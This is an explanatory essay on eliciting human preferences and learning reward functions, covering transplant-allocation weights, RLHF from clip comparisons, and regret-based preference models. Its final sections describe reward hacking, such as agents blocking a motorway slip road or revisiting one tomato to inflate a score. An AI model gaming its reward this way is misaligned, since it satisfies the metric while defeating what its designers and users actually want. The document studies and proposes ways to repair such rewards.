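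The method has an advantage when there are many users, because the planner needs at most k bases however many there are. Only the benchmark and the ratios depend on a user's answers, and there are at most k possible benchmarks.

### What the user means by her answers

Diluting a policy turns the question into a standard gamble, so people who distort probabilities will distort the ratios too. The user must also value "do nothing" at exactly zero, as if it were a drive that saved no time and had no scenery. A driver who has to be somewhere will find staying at home much worse than that. If it is worth −20 to her, she will be indifferent at a p of about 0.97, and the planner will overestimate the motorway. This error happens to be harmless here, but the worse she finds staying at home, the closer all the ratios get to 1, until every policy in the basis looks as good as the benchmark.

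The answer "indistinguishable" is also ambiguous. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes indifference, where two options are equally good, from incomparability, where each option is better on some objective and the person won't choose. Shao and colleagues' user gives the same answer in both cases, and that answer ends the search for a ratio. Suppose the driver can't decide between the motorway and a 50% chance of the coast road because she can't weigh time against scenery. The planner then sets the ratio to 0.5 and calculates that scenery matters 4.5 times as much as time. It picks the coast road, which is worth 2 less to her than the hill road.

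Drago and colleagues instead let people say that two trajectories are incomparable, and use this answer to learn a separate reward for each objective. But this produces a set of policies that trade off the objectives differently, and somebody still has to choose between them.

### Describing a policy by a few trajectories

Nobody can judge how safe a car is from a policy written as a list of thousands of states and actions. Shao and colleagues propose showing the user a weighted trajectory set instead. It contains at most k + 1 trajectories that the policy could produce, with weights that add up to 1. The weighted average of their totals exactly equals the policy's expected totals.

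Their example is a trip to the airport. The road takes 40 minutes 90% of the time, but three hours if there is an accident. The subway always takes an hour. The road averages 54 minutes, so a user who cares only about average travel time prefers it. Suppose she also wants to avoid missing her flight, and would miss it only if the trip took three hours. She then has to weigh an average saving of 6 minutes against a 10% risk of missing the flight. If she takes the subway, the planner learns that a missed flight is worse for her than an extra hour of travel.

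Such a small set always exists because of Carathéodory's theorem. If a weighted average uses k + 2 or more vectors with k entries each, one can shift weight between them without changing the average until one of the weights reaches zero. Dropping that vector and repeating the step leaves at most k + 1 vectors.

The planner builds trajectories one step at a time because it can't list them all. With 100 states and 20 steps, there can be 100^20. It begins with the states that could follow the first action, and assigns each one its probability and the expected totals of a trajectory that continues from there. It reduces these to k + 1, extends each by another step, and reduces them again, repeating this until the last step. It never has more than (k + 1)|S| partial trajectories, where |S| is the number of states, and its running time is O(k⁴H|S| + kH|S|²).

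Drawing trajectories at random would be simpler, but it can miss rare events. A sample of 100 trips will probably not include a crash that happens once in 10,000 trips, even if safety is all the user cares about. If crashes are one of the objectives, the exact set has to include a crash with the right weight.

### Are the trajectories easier to judge?

Weighted trajectory sets avoid the fractional counts that interactive value iteration produces. The doctor sees whole patient histories, each with a percentage, instead of a count such as 0.31 critical weeks. With three reward levels, she compares at most three histories with three others, which seems manageable, but with ten levels there can be ten on each side.

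The histories also show the tutor details that the model ignores, such as the order of good and bad weeks, and she may well base her answer on them. If rewards are discounted, she also has to give later weeks less weight herself.

A more serious problem is that the set preserves only averages. Suppose a taxi takes 40, 60 or 120 minutes with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. If time is the only objective, two weighted trips are enough to represent the taxi. The planner could show a 40-minute trip with a weight of 69% and a two-hour trip with 31%, or a 60-minute trip with 92% and a two-hour trip with 8%. Both sets match the taxi's average of 65 minutes, but a nervous traveller might accept the taxi when shown one set and refuse it when shown the other. Her answer would depend on how the algorithm happened to compress the trajectories. A designer who anticipates this problem can prevent it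 by making long delays a separate objective.

Shao and colleagues didn't test any of this on people or in simulations. There is some evidence that people can compare policies when they see only the totals for each objective. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, ran a user study and applied their method to traffic regulation with the city of Amsterdam. They modelled preferences with a Gaussian process, which estimates an unknown function along with its uncertainty, so the user's value didn't have to be a weighted sum.

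Their participants liked ranking best. In each round, the program added one new policy and the person inserted it into an ordered list. The planner got as many comparisons from the list as from a series of pairwise choices, but it learned a full ranking and built a better model of the person's preferences.

Zintgraf and colleagues showed people only achievable policies, because they worried that unachievable ones could bias the answers and raise unrealistic expectations. A planner that followed this rule often couldn't use Shao and colleagues' method with ordinal rewards, since it would have to ask the tutor about a policy that earns the worst reward at every step, which may not be achievable.

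## Heart transplant allocation

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues ask about options that may not be achievable, unlike Zintgraf and colleagues. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, people compare imaginary results of a heart transplant system, and the planner uses their answers to learn how much each result matters. The planner can reuse these weights when the patients, the donors or the medicine change.

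More than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for an organ. Each time a donor heart becomes available, one patient gets it and the others keep waiting, so every choice affects the next. The current rules sort candidates into 68 tiers by medical urgency, blood type and distance, then rank those within each tier by waiting time. A patient in the third most urgent class 200 nautical miles away comes before one in the most urgent class 600 miles away.

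Lung allocation has already replaced such tiers with a weighted score for each patient, and hearts may follow. The organisers set the weights by asking people which of two patient attributes, such as blood type and distance, matters more. Zilberstein and colleagues object that this asks people about means instead of ends. Someone may favour the sickest patients because she expects this to save the most life, but a very sick patient may not live long after the operation, and the planner can forecast survival better than she can.

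They therefore ask about six results of the whole system, which they chose with the help of clinicians.

| Outcome | Scale |
|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 5 to 22 years |
| One-year survival of listed patients who get no transplant | 50% to 100% |
| Patients who get a heart within a year of listing | 40% to 100% |
| Transplant rate, patients from distressed communities | 20% to 80% |
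| Transplant rate, patients who are biologically hard to match | 20% to 80% |
| Average distance a heart travels | 0 to 1,000 miles |

The planner rescales each outcome to a score from 0 to 1, reversing the scale for distance so that a higher score is always better. A policy's value is the weighted sum of its six scores. Medical data can show that a policy gains one life year per heart and lowers the transplant rate by ten points, but not whether that is a good exchange, so the weights have to come from people.

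In each question, a person sees two profiles of six numbers. She chooses one of them or answers "too close to call", which in the basic model means that the two profiles have exactly equal value.

### Cutting planes

Suppose only life years and survival matter, with weights w and 1 − w. The planner starts at w = 0.5, the middle of the range, and builds two profiles that tie at that weight. With the study's settings, it asks a doctor whether she prefers 18.7 life years per heart with 80% survival or 15.1 life years with 90% survival. If she prefers the first, w is at least 0.5, and the planner discards the lower half of the range.

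The next question tests a w of about 0.79, the analytic centre of the remaining range, where the product of the distances to all the constraints is largest. This is higher than the midpoint, 0.75, because the original limit at 0 still counts as a constraint.

The admissible values of the six weights form a five-dimensional polytope. Each question cuts it through the analytic centre, roughly across its longest direction. The planner stops when no two points in the polytope are more than ε apart, so any weights in it are within ε of the true ones. But nobody has proved a limit on the number of questions this takes, and the method can stall when ε is small.

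The planner can allow for the tutor's mistakes by trusting each answer only to within a margin δ. In the example, a margin of 0.01 means her answer rules out only values of w below 0.476. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, this approach assumes she never makes a mistake when the difference is larger than δ.

### Sieving

The sieving method looks for the person's favourite profile instead of dividing up the set of possible weights. It considers only profiles whose squared scores add up to 1. Her favourite among these always has scores in the same proportions as her weights, so finding it also reveals the weights. For example, if her weights on life years and survival are in the ratio 3 to 4, her favourite is (0.6, 0.8).

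The planner lists enough candidate profiles that every possible profile is close to one of them. In each round, it draws a random sample of the candidates and asks the tutor to sort them from best to worst using pairwise comparisons. It then uses this order to remove every candidate that can't beat the best profile in the sample.

Suppose she ranks (0.5, 0.87) above (0.87, 0.5), so survival matters at least as much to her as life years. The planner can now remove (0.97, 0.26) without asking her about it, because (0.5, 0.87) is 0.47 lower in life years but 0.61 higher in survival. It can't remove (0.71, 0.71), because (0.5, 0.87) is 0.21 lower in life years and only 0.16 higher in survival. With more outcomes and longer rankings, the planner uses a linear program to search for combinations of her answers that justify a removal.

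The method comes from *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (2025), which also shows how large the sample must be. The size depends on the conic dimension k, which is the length of the longest chain of profiles, in order of preference, where the order of the earlier profiles never determines how the next one compares with the first. If the planner samples about 2k of N candidates, each round removes at least half of the candidates on average.

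We can see why by going through the candidates from her favourite downwards. A candidate survives only if the sampled profiles above it don't settle its comparison with the best one. Each survivor had a 2k/N chance of being in the sample, and each survivor in the sample lengthens a chain that can't be longer than k. So on average, at most k ÷ (2k/N) = N/2 candidates survive.

For d weights, Zilberstein and colleagues prove that the final estimate is within ε of the true weights (scaled so that their squares add up to 1), and that the expected number of questions is at most on the order of

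d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε))

The hidden constants matter a great deal. With six weights and ε = 0.05, the bound on the conic dimension is 118, which requires samples of 236 profiles. Sorting one sample would take more than 1,500 comparisons. The study's setting gives samples of roughly 20, so the guarantee on the number of questions doesn't cover the version participants used. The accuracy guarantee doesn't depend on the sample size, because the participant's answers justify each removal.

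It depends on those answers being correct. A removal can combine several answers, and their errors add up. In the study, the coefficients in any combination could total at most 4, so answers that were each wrong by up to 0.01 could produce an error of up to 0.04.

### Combining the two

The hybrid method starts with up to 30 cutting-plane questions and stops there if the weights are precise enough. Otherwise, it lists the candidates for sieving and takes as its starting point the one that scores best under the weights at the analytic centre. Before any further questions, it removes every candidate that can't beat this one under any weights still admissible. It then sieves as before, but also uses the earlier answers to remove candidates.

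The extra removals require no questions, so the hybrid keeps the accuracy guarantee of sieving, and its bound on the number of questions is only 30 higher. In practice it needs far fewer questions than sieving alone, because the cutting planes remove most of the candidates before the sorting starts.

### The fewest questions any method can need

Suppose there are two weights and the error must be at most 0.05. Consider ten values of w spaced 0.11 apart, from 0 to 0.99. No single estimate is within 0.05 of two of them. Two questions with three possible answers each produce only nine different records, so at least two of the ten values would share a record and receive the same estimate. That estimate would be off by more than 0.05 for at least one of them, so the planner needs at least three questions.

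This is called a packing argument, because it packs as many well-separated points as possible into the space of weights. With d weights, the number of points is at least a constant times (1/ε)^(d − 1). Q questions give at most 3^Q records, so

3^Q ≥ c(1/ε)^(d − 1)

and Q must grow at least in proportion to d log(1/ε). For six weights and an error of 0.05, this comes to about 14 questions if we ignore the constant c. It rises to about 22 if the person never answers "too close to call".

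A method by Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik nearly matches this limit. It runs a binary search on one attribute at a time and needs at most on the order of d log(d/ε) questions, where d is the number of outcomes. The bound for sieving grows roughly with the square of d.

### Perpendicular cuts

Cutting planes can also come with a guarantee if the planner controls the angles of the cuts. In *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) point out that an established method can make several nearly parallel cuts in a row, which make the region thinner in one direction but leave it just as long in the others.

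Their method finds the smallest ball that contains the remaining region, then makes a set of cuts through its centre, all at right angles to each other. For N weights that add up to 1, this takes N − 1 questions. What is left fits into one corner piece of the ball, and the radius of the smallest ball around that piece is at most

√(1 − 1/(N − 1))

times the old radius.

In the paper's example, a simulated person has weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The planner starts with only the constraints that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the first ball has a radius of 0.71. The first question is whether she prefers (0, 0.7, 0.08) or (0.7, 0, 0). These are worth 0.374 and 0.14 to her, so she picks the first. After one more question, at right angles to the first, the radius is 0.45, below the guaranteed maximum of 0.5.

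With six weights, each set of five questions is guaranteed to shrink the radius by only about 11%, so reducing the error to 0.05 could take 165 questions in the worst case. In a test with 100 simulated headphone buyers, the planner needed about 10 questions to be certain which attributes each buyer liked or disliked, while the guaranteed maximum was 39. It also generally reduced regret faster than the established method.

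| Method | Questions for d weights and an error of ε |
|---|---|
| Any method | at least on the order of d log(1/ε) |
| Binary search on each attribute | at most on the order of d log(d/ε) |
| Perpendicular cuts | at most on the order of d² log(1/ε) |
| Sieving and the hybrid | on average, at most on the order of d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)) |
| Cuts through the analytic centre | no known limit |

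Wei and colleagues assume that every answer is correct but describe several ways to relax this assumption. Bertsimas and O'Hair add yes-or-no "flip" variables, which let the planner treat a limited number of past answers as wrong. This suits someone who occasionally selects the wrong option by accident, whereas the margin δ in the heart study suits someone who misjudges close comparisons. Bayesian methods keep a probability distribution over the weights and update it after every answer, so no answer permanently rules out any weights. Chen and Liu use maximum likelihood, with constraints on the shape of the utility function.

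### Simulated and real respondents

To choose a method, Zilberstein and colleagues simulated people with random weights on six outcomes, using 20 sets of weights for each level of precision. Choosing questions at random didn't reach the target within 250 questions. Sieving took more than 100 questions when the permitted error was small, and cutting planes took up to about 50. The hybrid needed fewer questions than sieving, cutting planes or a method based on minimax regret, and about as many as binary search.

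They chose the hybrid over binary search because it copes better with mistakes. When they added random errors to the comparisons, the hybrid's estimates were 30% more accurate than binary search's. At the highest noise level, the error still reached 0.35, seven times the target.

Among the imaginary profiles, the share of value lost is only half the square of the error, so an error of 0.35 loses about 6% of the value and an error of 0.05 loses about 0.1%. If a loss of 1% is acceptable, the planner could stop at an error of 0.14 and ask people fewer questions. With real policies, though, the loss can grow in proportion to the error instead of its square.

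The study then recruited real people from academic communities. Twenty-six finished, after about 40 questions on average, and another 22 gave up after about eight. An earlier version with 22 finishers reported a range of 26 to 74 questions. Of the 26 who finished, 14 had doctorates and 16 were 35 or younger. The demographic data cover age, education, ethnicity and region, but not whether anyone was a patient or a clinician. The respondents were therefore not a representative sample of the public, and the weights can't be taken as patients' preferences.

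After the session, each person answered ten more random questions. In the earlier version, the learned weights predicted 82.7% of these answers. The figure rises to 94.8% if we accept errors where the two profiles differed in value by at most 0.1. That tolerance is generous, because the best new policy in the policy tests below beat a simple alternative by only 0.088.

### What the weights did to the policy

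To turn the weights into a policy, Zilberstein and colleagues computed the best allocation for January to March 2019 as if they had known which patients and hearts would arrive. They then trained a neural network to imitate those choices without that knowledge, and tested it in a simulation of April to December 2019. The table shows the earlier version's results. The greedy policy gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years.

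| Outcome | Average weight | Current rules | Greedy | New policy | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years per heart | 0.39 | 4.5 | 10.2 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Survival without a transplant | 0.30 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.6% | 88.0% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.13 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 0.07 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 60.4% | 65.8% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 0.06 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 57.8% | 57.1% |
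| Miles per heart | 0.05 | 610 | 745 | 603 | 353 |
| Total value | | 0.278 | 0.407 | 0.495 | 0.519 |

With these weights, one more life year per heart is worth about 4 points of survival or 11 points of the one-year transplant rate. The new policy reaches 95% of the hindsight value, compared with 54% for the current rules. In the revised version, the current rules reach 66% and the new policy still reaches 95%.

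These percentages depend on where each scale starts. If the survival scale began at 0% instead of 50%, with each point worth the same, every policy would gain 0.30. The current rules would then reach 71% instead of 54%, although nothing would have changed for any patient. The new policy closes 90% of the gap between the current rules and hindsight, a measure that does not depend on where the scales start.

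Nearly nine tenths of the improvement comes from life years. The simulation has to estimate these with a statistical model, because nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a different heart or none. If the model is wrong, a policy that prioritizes patients with high estimates will look better than it is.

The comparison is also weak evidence for the value of asking people. The new policy is better than the current rules on five outcomes and only 0.7 points worse on the sixth. Anyone who gives life years at least a fortieth of the weight they give to hard-to-match patients would prefer it, and fewer than 40 questions would be enough to establish that. The weights matter more when choosing between policies that are all well optimised. Comparing the new policy with one optimised for equal weights could measure the benefit of eliciting weights, but the earlier version's tests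 didn't include such a policy.

### Whether a weighted sum is enough, and whose weights to use

A weighted sum can't express every reasonable view of fairness. Someone might insist that at least half of hard-to-match patients receive a heart, no matter how much the other outcomes worsen. Someone else might care about the gap between disadvantaged patients and everyone else, but the six outcomes include only the rate for disadvantaged patients.

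Zilberstein and colleagues defend the weighted sum partly by showing that the alternative is hard. If a person's values can take any form in which more of an outcome is never worse, the number of questions needed to find the best result for even two people can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. The proof uses people who may accept or reject each package of half the outcomes, independently of their choices about other packages. With 20 outcomes there are 184,756 such packages, but with six there are only 20. So the theorem is a better argument against general preferences in large problems than in this one.

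They also tested whether language models could find a pattern that the weighted sum didn't capture. Thirteen respondents had explained at least one of their choices in writing. Three language models read these explanations and the earlier answers, then predicted the answers to the extra questions. None was more accurate than the weighted sum, even when also given the weighted sum's prediction. This is only mild evidence for the linear model, because the 13 people gave only about 130 test answers and the language models may have failed to detect a pattern.

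The study combines the respondents' weights by averaging them, which amounts to maximising the sum of their values. This avoids the circular preferences that majority votes can produce, but it hides disagreement. The average weight on survival was 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.20, which means many respondents would have chosen trade-offs quite different from the average.

The average also depends on how each person's weights are scaled. Suppose one person cares only about life years and another cares equally about life years and survival. If each person's weights add up to 1, the average gives life years three times the weight of survival. If the squares of the weights add up to 1 instead, as in the study's formula, the ratio is 2.4, because the person with broader concerns has more influence. Comparisons can't determine which scale is fair, because they show how each person ranks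 the profiles but not how much the outcome matters to one person compared with another.

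## Reward functions learned from people's comparisons of behaviour

Zilberstein and colleagues had to choose six outcomes, and a scale for each, before they could ask anyone about heart transplants. For many tasks, nobody can write such a list. Someone who wants a simulated robot to do a backflip can't say which joint angles and speeds deserve the best reward level, but she can watch two clips of the robot and say which is better.

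Learning a reward function from a tutor's comparisons of behaviour clips is harder for the planner than learning one from ordered reward levels. With k levels in a known order, the planner only has to find k − 2 numbers. It has no given set of levels when it learns from clips, so it must also infer which features of the behaviour the tutor is responding to.

### Learning a reward from short clips

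Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the method that most later work builds on. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more predicted reward.
2. A program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the agent's behaviour and shows them in pairs to a person. She picks one, calls it a tie, or says that she can't compare them.
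3. A neural network, the reward network, adjusts its predictions to fit all the answers so far.

The reward network maps the agent's observation and action at each step to a number. These numbers add up to a predicted total for each clip, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two totals into the probability that a person prefers one clip to the other. Christiano and colleagues allow for slips by assuming that 10% of answers are random. They train three networks on resampled answers, average their predictions, and mostly ask about pairs on which the three disagree. On some tasks, choosing pairs this way worked less well than choosing them at random.

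| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Close to training with the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, but no progress past the first level of Qbert |
| Backflip by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |

People took three to five seconds per answer, so 700 answers took less than an hour, not much longer than the 33 minutes estimated earlier for 66 comparisons of count vectors. However, each result with human answers comes from a single training run, and the researchers themselves gave the answers for the backflip and two of the robotics tasks.

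The timing of the questions matters too. When the program gathered all its answers at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it kept rallies going endlessly. The reward network had learned only from early, clumsy play and predicted reward poorly for later play. Interactive value iteration doesn't have this problem, because an answer about reward levels applies to any behaviour that yields those levels.

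In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) describe a program that looks for the question whose answer should leave the plausible reward functions in closest agreement about behaviour, for example about how to rank trajectories. It can skip questions about differences that would not change the ranking, much as minimax regret ignores rewards that can't affect the choice of policy. The program did up to 85% better at learning rewards that carry over to a new setting than choosing questions for their information about the reward parameters.

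### Language models and more informative answers

Developers use the same method to train language models. A person compares two responses to a prompt, and a reward model learns to score them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that the best-known systems treat each response as a single step. If the model of the person's comparisons uses only the reward for that step, the comparisons contain no information about the discount factor, so a designer has to choose it some other way.

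A choice between two options provides at most one bit. If the tutor can also say "slightly better" or "much better", there are five possible answers, including a tie, and each answer can provide up to 2.3 bits. Christiano and colleagues' training formula can already handle such grades because it represents an answer as two shares that add up to 1, with 1 and 0 for a clear choice and 0.5 each for a tie. A designer could record "slightly better" as 0.75 and 0.25. The network fits this answer best when the preferred option's total predicted reward is about 1.1 higher than the other's, whereas for a clear choice a larger difference always fits better.

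Grades would be especially useful when the order of the reward levels is already known. Suppose a doctor calls a well week slightly better than a stable one, and a stable week much better than a critical one. The order of the levels already implies both preferences, so her answers would add nothing without the grades. The grades imply that the gap between critical and stable is larger than the gap between stable and well. If critical, stable and well are worth 0, x and 1, then x is above 0.5. The planner can use this inequality to narrow the admissible reward set, but it's only valid if "slightly" and "much" mean the same to her in every question.

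The person can give a reason instead of a grade. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue. A reward network can fit all the answers by rewarding red, and then give a higher reward for picking up a small red box than a large blue one. The reason "because it picks up the large box" removes the ambiguity between size and colour.

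The method turns the reason for a preference into a direction in the space the network uses to represent trajectories. It splits the predicted reward into a part along that direction and a remainder, and trains the network so that the first part accounts for the preference. In simulated tasks, this made the learned reward up to 1.5 times as accurate when misleading cues such as colour changed. A planner that counts known reward levels can't be misled by colour in this way, because somebody has already decided that the reward depends on size instead.

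### Do people add up rewards?

Christiano and colleagues assume, as Weng does, that people compare sequences by their total reward. Knox and colleagues test this against another possibility, that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning the value that its decisions lose compared with the best ones. When every action has a certain outcome and there is no discounting, the regret of a clip is

V∗(first state) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V∗(last state)]

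where V∗ is again the optimal value of a state. The sum ignores where a clip starts and ends, but the regret includes both. In one clip, for example, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In another, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, because only the scrape has cost anything so far, yet most people would presumably prefer the second.

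To find out which model fits better, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van lost 1 for each step on an ordinary road and 2 for each step on brick, gained 50 at its destination, and lost 50 if it hit a sheep. After playing the game, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

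The regret model predicted these answers slightly better than the summed-reward model. Its average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to giving the actual answers a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, so neither model predicts individual answers reliably.

Pairs whose total rewards differed by the same amount give more direct evidence. Among these pairs, participants still favoured the route that left the van in a better position relative to where it had started, with a correlation of at least 0.3. Adding up rewards alone would not explain this preference.

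With about 20 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model did, but with 180 or more, both always did. This comparison includes a second batch of questions that the researchers added only to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, that model's policies did worse than random driving.

One reason is that the van's trips can end, and the first section showed that adding a constant to every reward can then change the best policy. If two clips have the same number of steps, the constant raises both totals equally, so we can't distinguish a reward of −1 per step from a reward of +1 per step by comparing totals. With +1 per step, the van's best policy would be to avoid its destination.

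*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the planner treats their answers as comparisons of summed reward. The planner then learns each action's negative regret as if it were the reward. This can be harmless in the original problem, because the best action in every state gets 0 and all other actions get less, so an agent that maximises these false rewards still takes the best actions.

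The mistake matters when the problem changes. In the two-state example, with x = 0.75, action b is optimal and action a has a regret of 0.05, so the planner learns a reward of −0.05 for a and 0 for everything else. If b changes so that it always leads to state 2, as in the section on minimax regret, a becomes the better action because x is above the new tie at 2/3. But the false rewards are still higher for b, because they include the old probabilities.

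These results support the earlier concern that a doctor comparing lists of reward levels will imagine what comes after each list, though they don't test it directly. Knox and colleagues' participants saw a van on a map and could judge its last state, which a list of reward levels doesn't show. Suppose x is 0.4 and there is no discounting, so that a well week followed by a critical one is worth 1 and two stable weeks are worth 0.8. If the doctor chooses the stable weeks because of what she imagines will follow, the planner will wrongly conclude that x is at least 0.5.

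Showing totals without any order can reduce this problem, because no week comes last. One can also compare complete trajectories. If actions have deterministic outcomes and both trajectories begin and end in the same states, summed reward and regret give the same ranking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses complete trajectories in most of its tests for this reason. But a single answer about hundreds of steps doesn't show which steps determined it.

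### Teaching people to compare in the way the planner assumes

Researchers can try to change how people answer instead of changing the model to fit people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game.

In the first experiment, 39 people saw the total reward of each clip, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers. Each display moved people's answers towards the matching model, and for most training set sizes, the rewards learned from those answers led to near-optimal driving more often. This shows that people's answers can change, but the method isn't practical because it requires already knowing the true rewards.

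The second experiment tested training, with ten people in each group and 50 comparisons per person. One group learned to add up rewards, another to calculate regret, and a third got no special training. Both kinds of training brought people's answers closer to the model they had been taught. Training in regret also led to better reward functions, but training in summed reward led to comparatively poor ones, so getting people to follow the assumed model isn't enough to produce a good reward function.

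Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained people on the delivery game and had them compare clips from an unfamiliar game about a spaceship. People who had learned to add up rewards still did so, but training in regret had no detectable effect. The people trained in regret also reported more difficulty concentrating. In the remaining experiments, the researchers changed only the wording of the question, and the change had a clear effect for some combinations of model and game but not for others.

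All the observed effects of the displays and the training were statistically significant (p < 0.01), so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but they may still be small. The tests also compared individual answers, and 500 answers from ten people are weaker evidence than 500 answers from 500 people.

These results are fairly encouraging for ordinal reward MDPs. Planners for these MDPs require the tutor to add up rewards, which was the easier rule to teach and the one that carried over to a new task. A short practice session before the real questions therefore seems worthwhile. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a minimal version, an instruction to judge only the events they saw in the clip. But participants in the training experiments had learned the true rewards beforehand, so the researchers could check their answers. Nobody knows a doctor's true rewards, so it would be hard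 to tell whether training had helped her express her preferences or replaced them with the trainer's.

### Comparing groups of clips

People may also be able to answer more questions in the same time. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) built an interface that sorts clips into clusters of similar behaviour and displays them in a circular chart. The user chooses two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. The program turns this judgement into several pairwise preferences. For example, a group of five and a group of eight give eight pairs, enough for every clip to appear at least once. Using all possible pairs (40 in this example) often left the agent stuck with a mediocre policy.

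Ten people with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning tried both this interface and ordinary pairwise comparison, in varying order. They had 21 minutes with each to teach a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward.

| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences given in the same time | – | 86.7% more |
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average true reward of the final policy | 648 | 1,043 |

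The groups produced a better policy in seven of the ten sessions, but there were so few participants that Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim the improvement in average reward is statistically significant. The participants found the group interface more efficient but harder to use, and one called it more cognitively demanding.

The 86.7% is calculated over the preferences that the program derived, not the judgements that people made. Eight preferences derived from one judgement are less informative than eight separate judgements, because a mistake in that one judgement affects all eight preferences.

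In simulations of six tasks, exploring the clips and comparing groups of them produced policies that scored 69% higher on a normalised scale than those from pairwise comparison, a statistically significant difference. When both methods used the same number of preferences, the advantage was smaller and no longer significant, so much of the gain seems to come from having more preferences. The simulated users also chose their groups using the true rewards, which a real person can only estimate by eye.

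A tutor in an ordinal reward MDP could sort count vectors or patient histories in the same way. However, the tutor couldn't see at a glance which lists of numbers belong together, as people can with clips of a hopping robot.

### Reward hacking

All these methods start with no information about what the person wants, although she could often write down a reward function that is roughly right. Using that function risks reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score on the written reward by behaving in a way the designer doesn't want. The agent in the first section that stood at the water and kept drinking is one example. In another, a designer rewards a fleet of self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic on a motorway, and the cars learn to block the slip road so that nobody can join and slow the traffic down.

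An agent can still exploit a reward learned from comparisons. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes an agent that has to water all the tomatoes in a small grid. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. A reward network was trained from scratch on 1,800 comparisons in which trajectories with more visits to tomatoes were better, so it rewarded every visit, and the agent stayed with a single tomato.

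### Repairing a hand-written reward

The repair method keeps the designer's reward and learns a correction to add to it. It needs a reference policy, which can be a simple rule or the policy already in use and doesn't have to be good. In each round, the program trains a new policy on the current reward, and the tutor compares the new policy's trajectories with those of the reference policy. A neural network then learns a correction that fits her answers.

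Many different corrections to the written reward usually fit the tutor's answers. If the tutor prefers the reference trajectory but the written reward is higher for the other, a correction could raise the reward of the reference trajectory or lower that of the other. The method tends to lower the other's, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewarding something too much. Where the written reward already agrees with the tutor's answer, the method tends to leave it unchanged. Both tendencies weaken as answers accumulate, so they don't permanently prevent other corrections.

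Two small MDPs show when this works. In both, the agent makes one choice between four actions, which lead to states s1 to s4, and the reference policy always goes to s3. The numbers here are illustrative:

| State | Written reward | After one comparison | True reward, first MDP | True reward, second MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| s2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| s3 (reference) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
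| s4 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

The written reward sends the agent to s1, the worst state. The tutor compares s1 with s3 and prefers s3, so the program lowers the reward for s1 until it is below 5. Now s4 has the highest reward, and in the first MDP it is the best state. One comparison was enough there because the written reward's only serious error was at s1, and it ranked the other three states correctly.

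Without the written reward, the planner would need at least three comparisons, because every state except the best has to lose at least once. With 1,000 states, it would need at least 999. The written reward accounts for only part of this reduction, because the planner also has to ask the right question. If it compared random pairs of the 1,000 states, it would take an average of 500 questions to reach one that involves s1.

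In the second MDP, the best state is s2. The first round is the same as before and sends the agent to s4. The tutor then compares s4 with s3 and prefers s4, which agrees with the current reward, so the program makes no further changes. The agent never tries s2 and gets a reward of 7 instead of 9. The method can correct a reward that is too high because the agent seeks it out and the tutor sees the result, but the agent may never visit a state whose reward is too low.

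Repair can also stop too soon when no reward is too low, because the agent's choice only has to beat the reference. Suppose s4 has a true reward of 5, while s2 has a written reward of 7 and a true reward of 6.5. The agent still goes to s4, the tutor still prefers it to s3, and the program stops. The paper proves that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the tutor judges by regret without error and compares every pair of trajectories that the two policies can produce.

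Another version of the method compares other pairs of policies when they would provide much more information. In finite MDPs whose trajectory rewards are weighted sums of known features, this version's average loss per round goes to zero. The tests didn't use it, because choosing those pairs is intractable in large problems.

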